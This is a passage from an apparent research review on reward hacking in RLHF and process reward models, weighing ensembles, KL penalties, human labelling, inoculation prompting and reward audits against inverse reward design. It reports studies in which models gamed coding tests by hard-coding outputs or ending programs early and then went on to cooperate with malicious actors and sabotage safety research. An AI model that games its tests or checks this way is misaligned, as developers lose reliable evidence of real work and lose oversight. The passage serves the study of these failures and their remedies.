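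Taking the minimum also makes the result depend on each model's reference point, which is arbitrary. Reward models that learn from comparisons learn only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one model's scores for that prompt changes nothing it has learned. Suppose one model scores two answers 2 and 0, and another scores them 0.5 and 1.5. The minimum favours the first answer, by 0.5 to 0. If the first model's scores were 12 and 10 instead, the minimum would favour the second answer, by 1.5 to 0.5. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero. They still found the minimum worse overall than the other rules, and the average usually did about as well as any of them.

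### Reward models with built-in uncertainty

Training five separate models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less, including ones that put several scoring layers on one shared network or average the parameters of models trained under different conditions. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence, models that share most of their network will probably also share more of their errors.

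Other researchers build the uncertainty into one model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a probability distribution for the model's internal description of a response, to allow for ambiguity in what people prefer, and another for the weights that turn this description into a score, to allow for the model's own uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) scores each candidate answer by $\hat r - \lambda\alpha$, where $\hat r$ is the ordinary reward and $\alpha$ estimates how unfamiliar the answer is to the reward model. This directly addresses Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation, because an unfamiliar answer can lose points even if a second model would give it the same score.

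BayesianPRM, from *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), is the closest of these methods to a cautious process reward. It separates uncertainty about the PRM from uncertainty about the policy and adjusts the step scores for both. On benchmarks that combine images and text, it improved reward prediction and answer selection. But ordinary PRMs also did well at selecting answers before they failed as rewards.

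### Staying near familiar text

The usual way to keep a language model near familiar behaviour is to subtract a penalty from its expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from it. If the policy always writes one text that the original model would have written with probability $p$, the divergence is $-\ln p$.

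Suppose the original model would write the opening sentence and stop once in 100,000 attempts. A policy that always does so has a divergence of 11.5 from the original model. If this raises the step reward from 0.1 to 1, the penalty outweighs the gain of 0.9 only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.08. The best policy writes this empty response less than once in a thousand attempts at $\lambda = 0.2$, but almost always at $\lambda = 0.05$. Gao and colleagues' models, which learned to write filler steps, were also trained with a penalty of this kind.

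A penalty large enough to rule out the empty response would also rule out a brilliant correct solution that the original model finds once in 100,000 attempts, because both have a divergence of 11.5. Eisenstein and colleagues note more generally that a KL penalty does not correct errors in the reward model, and that developers want the policy to move away from the original model when they can be confident of an improvement.

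IRD allows for that confidence. When the robot compares every path with its average behaviour in training, it takes an unfamiliar path whenever all the plausible rewards rate that path higher. The KL penalty applies whether or not the plausible rewards agree. Coste and colleagues combine a cautious ensemble with a small KL penalty, and the combination is therefore closer to IRD's planner than either part alone. The ensemble distinguishes between kinds of unfamiliar text, and the penalty limits the harm from errors that the ensemble's members share.

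A PRM that ranks the original model's answers well resembles the correlated proxies that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan studied. Because a language model's state is the text so far, their penalty on unusual states would penalize unusual text. The penalty worked in their traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, but those results don't show how large it would have to be for step scores.

### Asking for more labels

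Having people label steps that the policy writes during training is the PRM equivalent of asking the designer. In the example above, two labels on disputed steps settled a question that a million other labels could not, so which steps people see may matter much more than how many they label.

Disagreement within an ensemble is an obvious way to choose those steps, but it misses errors that all the members share. If all five give the opening sentence full marks, nobody will be asked about it. A developer could also check high-scoring responses at random. A sample of 100 will almost certainly include a worthless response if 5 per cent of them are worthless, but has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one if only one in a thousand is.

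A developer who waits until the hack is common may not have enough time to respond. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs collapsed within about five updates of the first bad response. The developer would have to check often and be able to stop the run and restore an earlier version of the model.

DeepSeek's repeated retraining of its proof verifier is the closest large example, though automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a scorer trained in turn often settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. A person who labels a disputed step adds information that neither the policy nor the scorer has, but an automatic label may not.

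### Why the model's understanding is not enough

A capable language model might infer that the developer wants valid reasoning. For an IRD robot, this would be enough, because the robot chooses its actions based on what it infers. Reinforcement learning instead updates the model based on the score its output receives, regardless of what the model understood while writing it.

Suppose the model writes four responses to the hard problem, and each is scored on how well it reads. One is polished nonsense and scores 1, and the other three are genuine attempts that score 0.6 each. Training weights each response by its score minus the average of 0.7, so the nonsense becomes more likely, with a weight of 0.3, and the genuine attempts become less likely, with a weight of 0.1 each. If the model wrote the genuine attempts because it had correctly inferred what the developer wanted, training makes it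 less likely to act on that inference again.

Doubt about the reward therefore has to affect the scores or the training procedure. Ensembles and uncertainty penalties change the scores, as does a scorer that interprets the designer's wishes. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a user writes a prompt that describes the desired behaviour or gives a few examples, and a language model such as GPT-3 judges an agent's behaviour against it. In all three tasks, the resulting agents matched the user's aims better than agents whose reward came from supervised learning. But the user writes the prompt once, before training, so the interpretation is still a fixed proxy that the agent may learn to exploit.

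### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

Another possibility is to leave the scores alone and change what the model reads before it answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this in coding environments that allowed reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the study and replicates its main results.

Anthropic's models learned to hack the tests and then behaved worse in unrelated situations. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault *emergent misalignment*. When the training prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This technique, *inoculation prompting*, was the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

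For their replication, Jose and Stastny gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the prompt hinted at both. Models that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt became clearly more misaligned, while those that learned to hack with one scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the environment.

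Two earlier papers, both from October 2025, found similar effects in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often in capitals. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less.

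In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later hacked less and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four prompts tested, it did better than before training, although every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much less well.

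### How far this supports the comparison with IRD

In these experiments, models learned different things from the same reward or the same example answers depending on the instructions around them. This is good evidence that context affects what a model learns from a reward, and it resembles IRD's claim that a reward's meaning depends on the world it was written for. Tan and colleagues add that a prompt's effect can depend on a fact the model has learned. An inoculation prompt that relied on an invented association worked only after the model had learned that association.

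But inoculation and IRD correct different things. IRD uses a flawed reward to estimate what the designer meant, whereas Wichers and colleagues describe their method as changing the instructions to match the flawed reward. If the prompt asks only for a program that passes the test, a hard-coded answer is what the developer asked for, so in that exchange the proxy matches the instructions. The developer also has to know about the hack in advance to describe it, while IRD is meant for situations that nobody foresaw.

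Jose and Stastny tested whether the lesson depends on what the model believes or on what it reads at the time. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model apparently accepted this explanation, since it came to describe hacking favourably and held to this view in debate, but this did not protect it from misalignment. After it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for hacking models that had neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt.

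Jose and Stastny had more success with documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views, since models that learned to hack also adopted those views. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will learn the intended lesson from a process reward just because it can correctly explain the reward's purpose.

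Inoculated models may also respond more to the form of a prompt than to its meaning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models that behaved well in standard tests misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was smaller but still present when the models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so Anthropic's method may have less of this problem, but Dubiński and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning.

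The prompt's wording can also matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. When they replaced "behave" with "respond", the prompt became much less effective. Preliminary results also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when asked.

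None of these experiments used step scores. With a PRM, the corresponding prompt might tell the model to write whatever the step scorer rates highly, whether or not it helps. That might keep the model from carrying a habit of writing filler into ordinary use. But it would not repair a training run that had collapsed into empty responses, because the model would have stopped practising mathematics.

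### Inferring a model's goals from its behaviour

Some researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer, from a trained model's behaviour, the reward it seems to follow. They use this kind of audit to find out what the model learned to pursue, rather than what the developer wanted, which is the aim of IRD.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward from the text of two small language models, with 70 and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models with a known reward to avoid toxic language, then looked for a second reward that would score the trained models' harmless text above toxic text from the original models. The recovered reward sorted toxic from harmless text with about 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, and it also worked as a reward for training new models.

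This is easier than finding an unknown hack. Joselowitz and colleagues knew the reward concerned toxicity and chose comparison texts that differed in it. An auditor who did not suspect that a model had learned to write polished nonsense would not know which texts to compare.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) therefore infer a probability distribution over rewards, which narrows as they add evidence in several rounds. The method also identifies unfamiliar prompts on which the auditor should not trust the inferred reward. They applied it to preferences for helpful answers and to a model trained to avoid toxic language.

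An audit like this could complement IRD for a PRM. If the developer wanted valid steps and the audit found that the model pursues steps that read well, the difference would reveal the fault. But the audit faces the same difficulty as the original labels, because the model's behaviour fits both goals on problems where its valid steps also read well. The auditor has to find problems on which the two goals lead to different answers.
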